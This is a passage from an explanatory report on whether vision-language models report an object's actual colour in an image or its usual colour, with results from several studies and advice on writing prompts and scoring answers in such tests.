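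This pattern was less common in the other models. With the "most" question, the two colours changed places at least once for 58 per cent of the images in LLaVA-Next, 25 per cent in Qwen2-VL and 11 per cent in Janus-Pro. On those images, LLaVA-Next switched to the colour in the image 1.24 times on average and to the usual colour 0.79 times. For Janus-Pro the figures were 0.50 and 0.69, so it switched to the usual colour more often. The paper's general account, that models start from the usual colour and later override it, fits LLaVA-Next best.

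The researchers then tried to control the answer by adding a steering vector to the activations in a few middle-to-late layers. The vector was the average difference between the activations for the "this" and "most" questions. On inputs that the models had got wrong, it changed the answer from the object's usual colour to the colour in the image in 90 to 94 per cent of cases, with an average of 92.5 per cent. The abstract of the conference version of *Pixels Versus Priors* gives this average as 99.3 per cent. The reverse change worked in only 46 to 57 per cent of cases. The vectors came from the same dataset as the test, so they might work less well on new objects.

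Lietzow and colleagues traced the usual colour to particular attention heads, the units that move information between tokens. They identified 8 to 24 heads per model that helped produce whichever answer the question called for. Setting these heads' outputs to zero changed 68 to 96 per cent of correct "usual colour" answers to the colour in the image, but changed at most 7.5 per cent of the answers about the image itself. The researchers conclude that models report the colour in the image by default and need extra processing to report the usual one.

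They had first chosen the heads by comparing two questions about the same image. When they instead compared two images with the same question, the difference was smaller, and removing the selected heads changed up to 40.6 per cent of the answers about the image. Reporting the colour in the image therefore also depends on particular heads in some models. All these figures cover only the images for which a model answered both questions correctly, between 73 and 212 of the 467.

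Other models make the opposite mistake. In *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (April 2026) studied ten models, some of which answered "yellow" when shown a blue banana. Those models encoded the colour in the image as strongly as the ones that answered correctly. We therefore can't assume that an untested model will report the colour in the image, or that it will report the object's usual colour.

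### Instructions to use or ignore the image

In *Seeing or Knowing?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) test both mistakes together. Their benchmark, WhatIfVis, has 3,049 examples, 282 of them about colour. The model receives the same image and question twice, once with the instruction "Consider only the image to answer the question" and once with "Ignore the image to answer the question". It passes only if it gives the colour in the image the first time and the usual colour the second. A model that ignores the instruction scores zero, while one that picks randomly between the two colours scores about 25 per cent.

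In July 2026, six open models from the Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families averaged 32.8 per cent on the colour examples, and the best scored close to 50. They tended to give the colour in the image even when told to ignore it. For example, one model said that a watermelon's shell is red because the picture showed a red one. When a sentence rather than an image gave the unusual colour, the models still averaged only 49.1 per cent, so part of the difficulty is following the instruction.

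Li and colleagues tested whether the models had lost the colour information by training an image generator to redraw pictures from a model's last layer. They trained it only on ordinary photographs, so it had no oddly coloured objects to copy. For each of three models, people viewed pictures redrawn from 50 recoloured images and identified the unusual colour in 94 to 98 per cent of them. Further training on 1,136 examples about other properties, such as what surrounds a building, raised the colour scores to nearly 80 per cent. Both results suggest that the models had the colour information but did not use it as instructed.

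These models have at most 9 billion parameters, so the scores may not apply to the much larger commercial systems in use at the end of 2026.

### How far a prompt changes object naming

All these colour tests ask the model to name a colour rather than the object. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) provide the closest evidence on object naming. They used the shape-and-texture conflict images described earlier, so their results do not isolate colour, but they show how much the prompt can matter.

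The neutral question was "Which option best describes the image?", followed by 16 class names. The models' shape bias ranged from 53 to 74 per cent, compared with about 60 per cent for the CLIP encoder that many of them contain. When the researchers asked for a short description instead, the average shape bias rose only slightly, from 61.6 to 63.9 per cent. The share of answers that matched either class fell from 78.9 to 71.0 per cent, because some descriptions were too general to match a class.

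The researchers then asked the models to identify the shape or the texture, and had a language model search for wordings with a stronger effect. With the most effective prompts, the shape bias of InternVL-Chat 1.1 ranged from 49 to 72 per cent, with little change in accuracy. The search used the same images as the test, so these prompts might have less effect on new images. Instructions also affected people, whose shape bias fell from 96 to about 70 per cent when they were told to ignore shape.

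The images were the same throughout, so the wording alone produced the 23-point range. If a tester used one prompt for the original photographs and another for the recoloured ones, a difference of this size could appear even if colour had no effect.

In *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting*, Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues (November 2026) repeated the search on newer models, using separate object classes for the search and the test. Prompts could make the models name the object in a chosen half of the image almost every time. They had much less effect on images that combined three objects, one each in the red, green and blue channels. The best prompts raised the rate at which Qwen3.5-9B named the object in the blue channel from 20.3 to 29.0 per cent, and the one in the green channel from 47.1 to 48.8 per cent.

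Linear probes help to explain this. They identified objects by position with at least 96 per cent accuracy at the best layer, but objects in the colour channels with at most 49 per cent. A prompt can't select information the language model does not receive in a usable form. Separating three overlapping pictures by channel is much harder than naming the colour of one strawberry, so this result does not mean the models fail to detect colour.

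### Writing the prompts and scoring the answers

Both images in a counterfactual pair need the same prompt, with any answer options in the same order. Each image needs its own conversation, because an earlier answer could influence the next one. The tester should use the model's most likely answer instead of a random sample, or repeat each question often enough to measure the random variation.

Before the main test, it is worth checking the abilities that the test assumes:

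- **Naming the object:** show the original photograph and a greyscale copy, and ask what the object is.
- **Naming the colour:** show a plain patch of the new colour and ask for its name. If the model calls the patch "purple", the same answer for the strawberry is not evidence that the object's identity affected it.
- **Knowing the usual colour:** ask about it without an image.

A failure on the recoloured photograph is easier to interpret when the model has passed these checks. The tester should report how many objects the model failed the checks on, and should not drop objects based on its answers to the recoloured images, since those answers are the result.

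The tester should also choose several wordings in advance and report the results for each. Suppose recolouring changes the model's name for the object in 4 per cent of pairs with "What is this?", 6 per cent with "Name the object" and 20 per cent with a list of options. Reporting only the average of 10 per cent would hide these differences. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) similarly uses a yes/no, a multiple-choice and an open question for each example. A list of options for the blue strawberry has to include "blueberry", or the model can't make the mistake that the tester is looking for.

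Open answers avoid this restriction but are harder to score. "A blue strawberry" should count as "strawberry", while "a berry" is too general to count as either fruit. Some answers may mention both fruits. Refusals should be counted separately, since GPT-4V refused to answer about 10 per cent of the multiple-choice questions in the 2024 study by Gavrikov and colleagues.

The scoring method can change the result considerably. Li and colleagues first required the model's answer to match the expected text, so "emerald" was wrong if the expected answer was "green". They also used a more lenient method, which checks only whether the model gives the right answer a higher probability than the competing one. Across all five kinds of question in WhatIfVis, the average score was 8.2 per cent with the strict method and 14.7 per cent with the lenient one. The lenient method doesn't penalise spelling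 differences or synonyms, but it can credit a model that would have replied with neither answer. For open answers, the tester can write a list of accepted synonyms before running the model, then have somebody score the replies without knowing which image each came from.
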